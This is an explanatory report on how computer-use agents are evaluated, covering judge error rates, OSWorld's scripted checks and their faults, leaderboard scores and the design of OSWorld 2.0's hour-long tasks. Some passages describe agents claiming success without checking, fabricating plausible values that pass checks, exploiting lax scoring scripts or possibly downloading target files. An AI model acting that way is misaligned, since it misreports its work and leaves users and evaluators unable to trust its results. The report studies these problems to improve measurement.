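# Evaluating computer-use agents on long desktop tasks

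## What a computer-use agent does and what a score measures

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its interface. It receives a screenshot, chooses a click, some keystrokes or a piece of code to run, and then receives a new screenshot. Developers build such agents because much software offers no other way for a program to control it. Researchers compare the agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Each task has a starting state of the machine, an instruction, and a method for deciding afterwards whether the agent did what the instruction required. The headline number is usually a success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed. It is calculated from one verdict per run, and those verdicts can be wrong.

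### One short task

*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, uses a small desktop task as its example: "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." The developer's program sends the model this instruction and a list of actions the model may request, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at pixel coordinates, typing text or scrolling. The model sends back a request, and the program carries it out on a virtual desktop and returns the result.

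After receiving a screenshot of the desktop, the model writes a line of reasoning (it will open the web browser to find a picture) and requests a left click at (512, 742), followed by a new screenshot. The program clicks, captures the screen and returns the image. In the next round, the model might click the address bar, type "pictures of cats" and request another screenshot, continuing until it has chosen and saved an image. When the model replies with text and requests no action, the program treats the task as finished.

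Nothing in this loop checks that a cat picture is on the desktop. The run ended because the model output no further actions, and the documentation warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point with a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may say the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

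### Trajectories, steps and harnesses

The record of a run is its trajectory. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a dataset for testing automatic judges of desktop agents, writes it as a sequence:

τ = (q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ)

Here q is the instruction, oᵢ is the screenshot the agent observes at step i, rᵢ is its reasoning, aᵢ is its action, and oₙ is the final screen. The sequence does not include the machine's state, and a screenshot shows only part of it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) therefore models the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes a hidden state, with some randomness, and the agent sees only an observation of that state. The hidden state can also make a run hard to judge. One agent in *CUARewardBench* correctly used the image editor GIMP to compress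 a picture to under 600 KB, but the screenshot did not show the file size, so a judge with only the trajectory could not confirm the success.

A step is one cycle of observing and acting. It can contain several tool calls, because many models now send actions in batches. For example, the click, the typing and the screenshot in the cat task can make up a single step with three calls. For this reason, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks from XLANG Lab, reports batched and single-action runs separately, both under a limit of 500 steps. Such a limit is called the step budget, and papers define it differently. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from the openJiuwen team at Huawei, counts only mouse, keyboard and window actions toward the budget and does not count shell commands or extra looks at the screen. Two agents with the same step budget may therefore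 have been able to do very different amounts of work.

Runs also end in different ways. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists three for OSWorld, an older benchmark of mostly short desktop tasks: the task finishes, the environment breaks (for example, an application crashes), or the budget runs out. The openJiuwen agent can also declare a task impossible, and the scoring function then uses both that declaration and the state of the machine. An agent that hits its limit may have done most of the work, which remains on the machine.

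The harness is everything around the model that makes this loop run. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* formalizes each step t as the harness building a context cₜ from the information it holds and the model π picking an action given that context, aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ). The harness also controls whether the action goes through and what reply the model gets afterwards, and it can inspect the machine before the first step. For example, the openJiuwen harness shows the model at most the three latest screenshots, counts unsaved edits for it, and blocks a call that keeps failing in the same way.

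A score measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic says in its guide to evaluations. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets its agent run shell commands on OSWorld 2.0, whereas the main official baselines typically rely on actions in the graphical interface. If its agent beats a baseline, the extra tools may be part of the reason.

### Four questions inside one success rate

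*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) states that a score shows only whether the grader awarded credit. Readers usually want to know more than that, and they have at least four separate questions.

**Did the machine end in the right state?** For the cat task, the state is right if a suitable image file is in the desktop folder. A script can check this, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as suitable, such as whether any file format or a cartoon cat will do. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) also point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that a final state may look correct even though the agent violated a constraint along the way. For example, if the user had asked for a picture from their own photo library, a downloaded one might pass the same check.

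*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines success on web tasks by the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" This standard can be looser or stricter than an exact comparison. The paper assumes that most users would forgive a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not the purchase of a warranty they never asked for. *CUARewardBench* has its human annotators apply a related rule to desktop runs: the final state must match the instruction, and the agent must not have caused unwanted changes that someone would have to repair. Harmless stray clicks do not count against the agent. Reasonable users will also disagree about some results, such as a table booked through OpenTable when the request named Resy, and checking the machine more carefully cannot resolve that disagreement.

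**Was each action sound?** An agent can save the cat picture in the wrong folder, notice, and move it, so a successful run can include a bad action. An agent can also work sensibly for most of a task and then ruin it near the end. Because a run's outcome doesn't determine whether each step was good, the *CUARewardBench* annotators deliberately labelled bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones.

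An agent with the same model and instruction may behave differently from one run to the next, so one success doesn't guarantee another. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues trace this variation to randomness in the model and the environment, instructions that can be read in several ways, and changes in the agent's plan between runs. They distinguish the chance that one run succeeds from the chance that all k runs succeed, which is called pass^k. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and it rises with k while pass^k falls. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For example, four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%.

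An average success rate does not show how consistently an agent completes the same task. Suppose one agent always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the others, while a second agent has an even chance on every task. Both average 50%. Over three independent runs, the first agent completes half of the tasks all three times, while the second does so for only one task in eight on average. Someone who has to leave the agent unattended would much prefer the first, provided they know which half it can do.

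The questions about the machine's state and the user's acceptance belong to **outcome evaluation**, which assesses what the run achieved. **Process evaluation** assesses how the agent worked, either action by action or against a list of criteria for the whole run. Rosset and colleagues compute a process score by dividing the points earned by the points available, counting only criteria that turned out to apply. In their standard example, a shopping agent finds the right product but then reaches a login wall and has no credentials. It receives full process credit but fails on outcome.

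That seems right as a description of the agent, but it would make a poor completion rate, since the user has bought nothing. The opposite mismatch is more worrying for claims about competence. Sediqin and colleagues note that a run that makes up a plausible value gets the same score as one that computed it, if the value passes the check. An evaluator cannot distinguish the two runs from outcome evidence alone, and repeating the run may not help if the agent makes up the same value each time.

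### Measuring the judge

In this report, a judge is any method that marks a run as "pass" or "fail", such as a script, a vision-language model reading screenshots, or a person. Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually from careful human annotators, which they treat as correct.

Take 100 runs, of which 30 truly succeeded. The judge passes 27 of those 30. It also passes 14 of the 70 failures.

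| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run truly succeeded | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Run truly failed | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

Papers summarise such a table with several different numbers:

- The **false-pass rate** is the share of true failures that the judge passes: 14/70, or 20%. Many papers call it the false-positive rate; specificity is one minus this rate.
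- The **false-fail rate** is the share of true successes that the judge fails: 3/30, or 10%. One minus this rate is recall, or sensitivity.
- **Precision** is the share of the judge's passes that are real: 27/41, or 66%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of the judge's fails that are real: 56/59, or 95%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right: 83/100, or 83%.
- **Cohen's kappa** measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

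Kappa corrects the observed agreement for chance. Let pₒ be the observed agreement, here 0.83. Let pₑ be the agreement to expect if the judge assigned its 41 passes and 59 fails without regard to the truth, which is 0.41 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.70 = 0.536. Then κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = 0.294/0.464, or about 0.63. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Accuracy alone can be high even when a judge doesn't distinguish passes from fails. A judge that failed every run in this example would be 70% accurate, with a kappa of zero.

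The false-pass rate is the share of failures that a judge passes, while the shortfall in precision is the share of its passes that are wrong. For this judge, the first is 20% and the second is 34%. The second is higher because there were more than twice as many failures as successes. *CUARewardBench* prioritizes precision and negative predictive value because developers use judges to select runs for training and need to trust the labels they keep. Estimating how often an agent succeeds requires the false-pass and false-fail rates instead.

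The judge in the example reports a success rate of 41% for an agent whose true rate is 30%. To get the general rule, let s be the true success rate. Passes come from two places. A fraction s of the runs succeeded, and the judge passes all of these except the ones it wrongly fails. A fraction 1 − s of the runs failed, and the judge passes some of those by mistake. Adding the two gives:

reported rate = s(1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − s)(false-pass rate)

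With the numbers above, that is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for language-model judges in general and shows that the reported rate is too high when s is below a threshold and too low when s is above it. The threshold is the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, which for this judge is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. At that point the reported rate is correct because the two kinds of error cancel, although the judge still misjudges about 13% of the runs.

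Here is the same judge, with both error rates fixed, applied to agents of different ability:

| True success rate | Reported rate | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 27% | 33% | 81% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 41% | 66% | 83% | 0.63 |
| 60% | 62% | 87% | 86% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 76% | 95% | 88% | 0.65 |

As tasks get harder, accuracy barely changes but precision falls sharply, and an agent that never succeeded would still get a reported rate of 20%. A precision or kappa figure measured on easy tasks therefore does not apply to hard ones, even if the judge is no worse at them. The judge may well be worse at hard tasks, which is a separate problem. Reported differences between agents also shrink. A true gap of 20 points, from 10% to 30%, becomes a reported gap of 14.

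If the error rates are known, the formula runs backwards:

s = (reported rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

For the example, this gives (0.41 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.30, the correct rate. In practice, researchers must estimate the error rates from runs that people have labelled by hand, and the uncertainty in those estimates makes the result less certain. For a judge with a false-pass rate of 30%, a false-fail rate of 10% and a reported success rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 labelled examples, even with an unlimited number of unlabelled runs.

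The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every agent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a comparison can reverse when this assumption fails. Suppose a second agent truly succeeds in 35% of runs, but its failures are more obvious, so the judge passes only 10% of them. Its reported rate is 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.10, or 38%, which is below the first agent's 41% even though the second agent is better. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates widens the false gap, to 30% against about 26%, because the correction divides any mismatch by the same 0.70. Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, on exam-style biology questions rather than computer use, with a confidence interval wholly on the wrong side of zero. The remedy is to label some runs from every agent and check that the judge's error rates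 match before sharing a correction between them. This extra labelling gives up part of the saving from using an automatic judge.

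## Checking the final state of the machine with scripts

A judge can be a short program that runs after the agent has stopped. It reads files and settings from the machine and compares them with what the task required. It can look up a file size that no screenshot showed, and it gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same data. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks that uses such programs as judges. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and most take a person a few minutes. Laboratories have compared their computer-use agents on OSWorld ever since, and its maintainers have had to repair the checks many times.

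### Setting up a task and reading the result

Each run takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. A snapshot stores the machine's complete state at one moment, and the benchmark restores it before each run to erase the previous agent's changes. A separate snapshot for every task would take gigabytes of storage per task, so Xie and colleagues restore a general one and then apply a setup configuration written for the task, which lists files to download, applications to open and windows to resize. Many tasks begin partway through some work, with a document already open, because people often want help at that point.

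After the agent's run ends, OSWorld saves open files or restarts an application where this is needed to access the data for the check. A getter function then fetches the data, and an evaluator function compares it with the task's requirement.

Writing the getters takes ingenuity because each application keeps its data in a different place. For a spreadsheet, the script opens the saved file and either compares it with a reference copy or checks one property, such as a frozen row. For the email program Thunderbird, it reads the profile folder and decrypts the stored account details with a reverse-engineering tool. If the task is to draft an email, there is no sent message to read, so the script inspects the composing window through the accessibility tree, a machine-readable description of the windows, buttons and text on the screen. If the right answer changes over time, like a researcher's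 citation count, the getter looks up the current value on the web when it runs.

Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions. Writing and testing the check for one task took about two hours, and the whole benchmark took nine computer science students roughly 1,800 hours.

Each evaluator returns a score from 0 to 1, and some give fractions for partly correct results. OSWorld's code averages the scores over all tasks and prints the result as the success rate, which is therefore close to, but not exactly, the share of tasks fully completed.

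### One task from start to finish

OSWorld's documentation includes the full file for a task in which the user wants to save the web page on the screen as a PDF on the desktop, with the default filename and the margins set to none.

The setup configuration starts Chrome with a debugging port open, which lets a script outside the machine inspect the browser later. It forwards that port to another one and opens a post from Lilian Weng's blog, which appears in the agent's first screenshot. One sensible route is to open the print dialog, choose to save as PDF, change the margin setting and save the file to the desktop.

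After the run, one getter looks for a file at an exact path, the desktop folder followed by the blog post's title. Another getter produces a reference PDF from the same web address, and a function called `compare_pdfs` compares the two files.

If the agent saved the PDF in the wrong folder, the getter finds nothing and the run fails, which is fair because the instruction named the folder. But if Weng changes the title of the post, Chrome's default filename also changes, and an agent that did everything right fails. The documentation lists the chance of such a change as "medium".

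If `compare_pdfs` compared only the text, it would pass a PDF with the wrong margins. Comparing images of the pages would catch that error, but might also fail a correct file over a small difference in how the page was drawn. The verdict therefore depends on how the function compares files, which neither the instruction nor the score shows.

A task file can also list several acceptable results joined by "or", or several conditions joined by "and". The task's author still has to think of each acceptable result in advance.

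### Tasks that nobody can complete

Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible. They ask for features that a program has dropped or never had, and Xie and colleagues took them from requests by real users. Ten involve the image editor GIMP. On these thirty tasks, the agent gets full credit if it ends the run with the action FAIL and no credit otherwise. Ending a feasible task with FAIL scores zero.

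It seems right to include such tasks, since an assistant that can recognise an impossible request is more useful than one that clicks around until its steps run out. However, an agent that immediately output FAIL on every task would score 30/369, or 8.1%. When the benchmark came out, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested scored less than that. They noticed that Gemini-Pro, working from screenshots, tended to give up readily and so received some undeserved credit.

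This strategy can't explain much of a score above 80%. But agents give no reason when they answer FAIL, so one that searched the menus and established that a feature was missing gets the same credit as one that misclicked and gave up.

The task's author can also be wrong about what is impossible. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a report by XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, describes a task to change the background of the code editor VS Code. The task's author had marked it as impossible because the built-in options did not allow it, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. An agent that did so would have scored zero even though it had done what the user asked.

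### What the final state leaves out

Earlier datasets of computer tasks mostly consisted of recorded human demonstrations. The grader showed the agent a recorded screen and compared its next action with the one the person took. Xie and colleagues objected that this assumes each task has one solution. Someone can open Chrome's print dialog from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut, but an agent that uses the shortcut is marked wrong if the person in the recording used the menu. A recording also continues the same way whatever the agent does, so it cannot test whether an agent explores sensibly or recovers from its own mistakes. OSWorld's task files also included a field for human demonstrations, which the maintainers are phasing out.

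Final-state checks accept any route to the right result, including one that breaks a constraint in the instruction. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that was told to use GIMP to cut a two-second piece out of a video but used the command-line program ffmpeg instead. A check that reads only the resulting video file cannot detect the substitution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed every OSWorld task, notes that in an extreme case an agent could find the public dataset online and download the target file, though it knew of no case where this had happened.

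Scripts can also miss damage elsewhere on the machine. In one task, the user wants to remove the tracking data that Amazon has saved, and the script reads the browser's cookies to check whether Amazon's are gone. An agent that deleted every cookie would also pass, but would log the user out of many other sites. A script could compare the remaining cookies with those present at the start, but its author would have to add similar checks for bookmarks, documents, settings and everything else an agent might disturb. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their functions "pay little attention" to unnecessary damage and that they found no efficient way to detect side effects.

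Authors also fail to foresee valid results. XLANG Lab lists several cases from OSWorld:

- A task asked the agent to join two CSV files, which are plain-text tables, without saying what to do with the second header row.
- A task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. A blank line lay between them, and the check accepted only one way of treating it.
- Some checks rejected spreadsheet formulas that differed from the reference but were equivalent to it.

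A script's checks can be too lax or too strict. Epoch AI found a task in which the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet, shown at 260% zoom, are too big to click on. The script only tests whether the zoom level went down, so an agent passes even if it zooms out to an unreadable 10%. The script for a car rental task is too strict. It requires noon for both pickup and return, but the task gives only the dates.

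### The July 2025 revision

Xie and colleagues had tried to prevent such faults. For each task, two authors who had not written it attempted it, and the team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Users still reported about 300 faults over the next 15 months. A team of around ten people spent about two months on repairs and released the repaired benchmark as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

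Many faults had nothing to do with the agent or the task's author. Websites changed their layout, so scripts that looked for a particular element no longer found it. Other sites identified the agent as a bot and blocked it or showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Booking tasks became impossible once their dates passed. The maintainers rewrote some checks to read the page's web address instead of its internal structure, replaced a few heavily protected sites with similar ones, and widened the booking periods.

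Some runs went wrong before the agent's first action. In one task, the agent must copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. The setup script placed the cursor by pressing the down key eight times in quick succession, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading. On a slow computer the cursor ended up elsewhere, and the agent had to solve a different task from the one the script would check. XLANG Lab found that scores depended partly on the host computer's speed.

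The remaining faults were in the instructions and the comparisons. "Green background" could mean many shades of green, so the script now accepts a range. Spreadsheet checks now ignore a stray dollar sign. A check on e-books now averages its component scores instead of multiplying them.

Most of the listed changes to the comparisons make them more forgiving, which should reduce false fails but may also allow more false passes. The sources of the complaints included OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Simular, all of which develop agents. A developer has good reason to report a point that its agent lost unfairly, and much less reason to report one that it gained unfairly. Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal overly strict checks than lax ones, though nothing suggests that anyone acted in bad faith.

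The revision also changed who runs the benchmark. Until then each laboratory ran its own copy, and XLANG Lab complained that people adjusted the environment or even the tasks to get higher scores. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* discloses that the company moved the dock, the bar of application icons, from the left of the screen to the right because this slightly improved performance. The maintainers now offer a common setup on Amazon's cloud service, which runs up to 50 virtual machines at once and cuts an evaluation from more than ten hours to under one. To get a verified result, developers give their agent's code to the maintainers, who run it and publish how it works, though the model itself can stay private. Institutions the maintainers trust may submit their recorded runs instead.

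Some variation remains because the *OSWorld* project site lets developers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which often fail during setup, and report on the other 361.

### From 12% to 86%

The best agent at launch scored 12.24%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' official results up to early August 2026, shows later scores. In the table, a framework is software that coordinates one or more models and often gives them extra tools. The first row comes from Xie and colleagues and the others from Yutori.

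| Date | Agent | Kind | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | model | 15 | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | model | 50 | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | framework | 150 | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | model | 100 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | framework | 100 | 72.6% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | model | 100 | 80.4% |
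| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | framework | 100 | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | model | 100 | 86.0% |

The December 2025 entry was the first verified result above the human baseline of 72.36%, but the framework made ten attempts at each task and selected one, an advantage the human testers lacked. With a single attempt, the version using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0%. Agents passed the baseline without repeated attempts in early 2026.

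The laboratories' own figures are similar. In the figures R&D World (2026) collected in June, Anthropic reported 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI reported 78.7% for GPT-5.5. The maintainers' run of Fable 5 scored one point higher than Anthropic's.

The rise is so large that much of it must reflect better agents, but the step limit and the tasks have also changed. The limit grew from 15 steps at launch to 100 for most recent entries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Accounts differ on how much the tasks changed. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checks and reworded instructions only when necessary, whereas Epoch AI reports that the July 2025 release altered most instructions and that the maintainers have edited about another 10% since. If those edits removed obstacles, an unchanged agent would score higher.

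A lead of two or three points among the top entries could easily be luck, because most entries come from a single run of the benchmark and scores vary between runs. Where developers repeated the run, the standard deviation was 1.5 points for one version of Agent S3 and 2.2 points for Holo3.

The remaining room for improvement is also doubtful. When the best scores were just under 70%, Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid. Some errors help an agent, and others make a correct run fail. The maintainers may have fixed some of them since. An agent that scores 90% may therefore be failing partly on tasks where no sensible action earns credit. Further gains could come from learning what the scripts accept rather than from using a computer better.

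### How many tasks need the graphical interface

Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. Some are terminal tasks by design, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. Others could be done by clicking through menus but have an equivalent command, such as installing a VS Code extension from a file. One reviewer categorised every task and a second checked a random sample, and the estimate reflects how often they agreed.

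In about another 30% of tasks, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this by clicking or dragging, but an agent can find out which file is open and change it with a few lines of code. The evaluator reads the saved file the same way in either case.

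Nearly half of the benchmark's tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface. The launch results already hinted at this. GPT-4 had the highest score, 12.24%, using only the text of the accessibility tree, while the best agent using only screenshots scored 5.8%.

The official results list models with no special channel for running code separately. This is useful but incomplete, because an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for handling spreadsheets, although its harness gave it no tool for running code. This is a legitimate way to do the task, and a user who wants the cells filled probably won't mind. But the score is then poor evidence of how well the agent would handle software where it can't use code instead of the interface.

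### What the human baseline measured

Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or used the software. They completed 72.36% of the tasks correctly, with a median time of 112 seconds per task.

The students succeeded on 85% of tasks that took up to a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes, and only 50% of those that took longer, which account for more than half of their failures. This baseline describes people new to the software, and experienced users might score far higher. For example, someone who edits images every day would presumably do much better in GIMP than a student opening it for the first time.

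Not all the failures show that the students lacked skill. Xie and colleagues did not analyse the causes, but Epoch AI suspects a mixture of unclear instructions, faulty tasks and limited motivation. Its two reviewers disagreed about whether an instruction to "align" a text box on a slide meant moving the box or the text inside it. A student who interpreted the instruction differently from the task's writer would fail despite knowing how to do both.

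The students also took the test in its 2024 form, before the maintainers repaired about 300 faults. XLANG Lab still used their old score in its 2025 comparison, and divided the best agent's 60.76% by it to describe the agent as having 84.4% of human capability. The same students would probably score higher on the repaired tasks, in which case agents would have overtaken them later than the table suggests.

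The same average score can also come from different abilities. The students scored between 70% and 75% in every category of software. In the run that set the record at the benchmark's launch, GPT-4 scored about 26% on everyday applications such as the browser and email, and under 4% on office documents. Xie and colleagues found that agents did comparatively well on tasks that a short program can solve, such as logging processor use for 30 seconds, and struggled with tasks people find trivial, such as removing the highlighting from a document. Current agents are far stronger, but an overall score of 86% still doesn't show which tasks they fail or whether a person would find those tasks hard.

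This benchmark differs most from a human job in the length of its tasks. According to an analysis cited by Epoch AI, the median task can be done in six clicks, keystrokes and text entries, and only about 5% of tasks need more than 50. Most are fragments of a larger piece of work, such as adding page numbers to a report somebody else wrote. An agent can pass nearly all of them without having to remember a decision it made an hour earlier or notice that an early mistake has spoiled later work. In June 2026 the maintainers released a successor, *OSWorld2.0*, whose tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. OpenAI reported results on it when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

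## How benchmarks with hour-long tasks are built

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, most of which take a skilled person more than an hour. By August 2026, the best agent on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark had completed 44% of them. Working time is the usual measure of a task's length, but a task can also be long because it takes many actions or because its later parts depend on its earlier ones. Designers can easily add working time and actions by joining short tasks together, but making later parts depend on earlier ones takes much more work.

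### What makes a task long

Two annotators independently estimated how long each OSWorld 2.0 task takes by choosing a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours. XLANG Lab took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints, which is the square root of their product. If one annotator chose one to two hours and the other chose two to five, the midpoints are 90 and 210 minutes, and the estimate is 137 minutes. These estimates are coarse, and many tasks share the same value.

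Estimates of how long tasks take can also be too high. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a benchmark of professional tasks written by experts, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers. As a check, experts did 96 of the tasks without having seen them before. They took 1.37 hours per task, compared with an estimate of 1.70 hours.

The number of actions depends on the agent as much as on the task. XLANG Lab reports in *OSWorld 2.0* that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when limited to one action per step, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190 on the same tasks. GPT-5.5, which does most of its work through code and files, made about 150 tool calls. An agent that gives up early also takes few actions.

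One of the benchmark's tasks, an expense claim, is a good example of dependence. The user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and hotels reimbursed. The receipts are in the user's email and the charges are in an online bank account. A policy document, already open on the screen, explains how to fill in the form. The user's employee number appears only in an earlier claim.

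In one recorded run, the agent read at step 9 that airfare belongs under account code 10120. It found the employee number at step 139, compared the receipts with the bank records at step 249, and started on the form at step 290. It submitted the claim at step 492. Misreading the policy at step 9 would have made the form wrong even if the agent filled it in carefully, but the agent would have had nearly 500 steps to notice the mistake before submitting.

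A benchmark designer could instead join thirty unrelated two-minute tasks into one. The result would take a person an hour and an agent hundreds of actions, but the agent could forget each part after finishing it. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each part would complete all thirty only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). It would be no worse at the thirtieth part than at the first, so the low score wouldn't show that it fails at long work. A joined task might still expose an agent whose memory fills up, but otherwise it mostly measures reliability on short tasks again, at greater expense.

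XLANG Lab accepted a task only if its difficulty came from steps that depend on one another. About 65% of the tasks require two or more applications or websites, but steps can also depend on one another within a single program. In one task, the agent must rebuild a metal bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. The instruction doesn't say which modeling operations to use, so the agent has to work out the shape from several flat views, choose a way to model it, compare the result with a photograph and revise it. One recorded run of this task took 202 steps.

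### Where the task ideas came from

Companies rarely publish a complete record of how their staff do a piece of work, because the files are confidential and the software is often their own. Public material consists mostly of beginners' tutorials and questions about isolated problems. XLANG Lab tried four ways of finding tasks, and one supplied about 90% of the final set.

One lab built its benchmark with a small group of annotators it had trained. They learned a field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software, and took task ideas from Reddit discussions and their own jobs. For each task, one annotator wrote the instruction, prepared the files, set up the machine and wrote the scoring code. A second annotator then looked for tasks that were impossible, duplicated others or had ambiguous criteria.

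Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks. They asked people to describe a task, supply the input files and specify the result. Respondents found it hard to judge how complex a task should be, and they rarely answered the follow-up questions needed to fill in missing context. For example, someone who files expense claims every month may not think to mention that the employee number is on last month's form, but details like that make the task hard for a newcomer. Interviews with practitioners produced better material but cost too much to do in large numbers.

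A language model could propose tasks faster than any of these people, but its proposals came with unrealistic files, and many strung together unrelated operations, the same flaw as in the thirty joined tasks. The proposals also didn't account for other valid solutions, so agents could have exploited the scoring. XLANG Lab kept using the model for ideas but had people design the tasks.

A weakness of the method is that its annotators learned many professions from public tutorials, which the lab describes as skewed towards beginners. The annotators may well have first-hand experience of expense claims and visa forms, but the tasks in circuit design or medical imaging could be closer to a good course exercise than to a specialist's daily work.

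### A computer with a history

The expense claim needs an inbox, a bank account and a reimbursement system, each with the right contents. XLANG Lab built or installed 31 websites for tasks like this and runs them itself. MailHub stands in for Gmail, VaultBank for an online bank and ExpenseFlow for Oracle's expense software. The invented names protect against trademark problems and stop an agent that has closed a tab from going to the real Gmail by mistake.

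Most of these sites share a framework that keeps each site's data in a structured text file. Before a run, the setup script writes the starting emails, transactions and earlier claims into these files. The agent sees ordinary web pages. After the run, the scoring program reads the data back, along with anything the agent uploaded. Using these sites avoids the changing layouts and bot checks that broke many tasks in the original OSWorld. It also lets a script read a submitted claim field by field, which a real bank or employer probably wouldn't allow. The agent can still search the rest of the web.

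The records on the machine have to agree, so annotators give each task a consistent user profile, with names, dates, amounts and past messages that match across sources. They adapt real documents where they can. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes, for a total of $2,353.99. An agent could easily copy the wrong figure, and a careful one would catch the mistake by comparing the figure with the bank charge.

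Ten of the tasks also change while the agent is working. In the expense task, a new email can force the agent to revise the claim. In a purchasing task that XLANG Lab describes, the agent works as an accountant and must fill in an order form according to rules that a manager has posted in a chat channel. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the channel only at the start will fill in the form according to outdated rules.

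In other tasks, the machine doesn't contain everything the agent needs, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user. It answers questions only from a fixed set of facts about the task, so an agent can't get it to do the work. In one such task, the agent must complete a visa application that requires proof of $18,000, and it should stop and ask the user because the bank certificate on file shows $12,000.

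In a recorded run, the agent did ask, and received a new certificate. It then questioned that one too, because the file was in a hidden folder with a random name and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one. XLANG Lab treats the second question as good judgement, and it may have been. But the odd location may result from how the benchmark delivers files, in which case the agent mistook a feature of the test for a sign of fraud. Only six tasks have the label for asking the user, so the benchmark provides little evidence about this skill.

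### Scoring the final state

An all-or-nothing score would treat an agent that never opened the expense form like one that got a single field wrong. XLANG Lab therefore divides each task into weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average. Let wⱼ be the weight of checkpoint j, with the weights adding up to 1, and let cⱼ be 1 if the machine's final state meets the checkpoint and 0 if it does not. Then:

partial score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

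The task counts as complete only when this sum is 1. The recorded expense claim scored 0.76. The agent submitted the form but made small errors in the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Epoch AI, which tracks results on *OSWorld 2.0*, uses the stricter measure for its chart and also keeps the partial score.

The scoring program applies every checkpoint to the final state, so the agent can work in any order, such as entering the hotels before the flights or starting with the bank. The user also suggested checking the receipts against the bank records, but the finished claim doesn't show whether the agent ever opened VaultBank.

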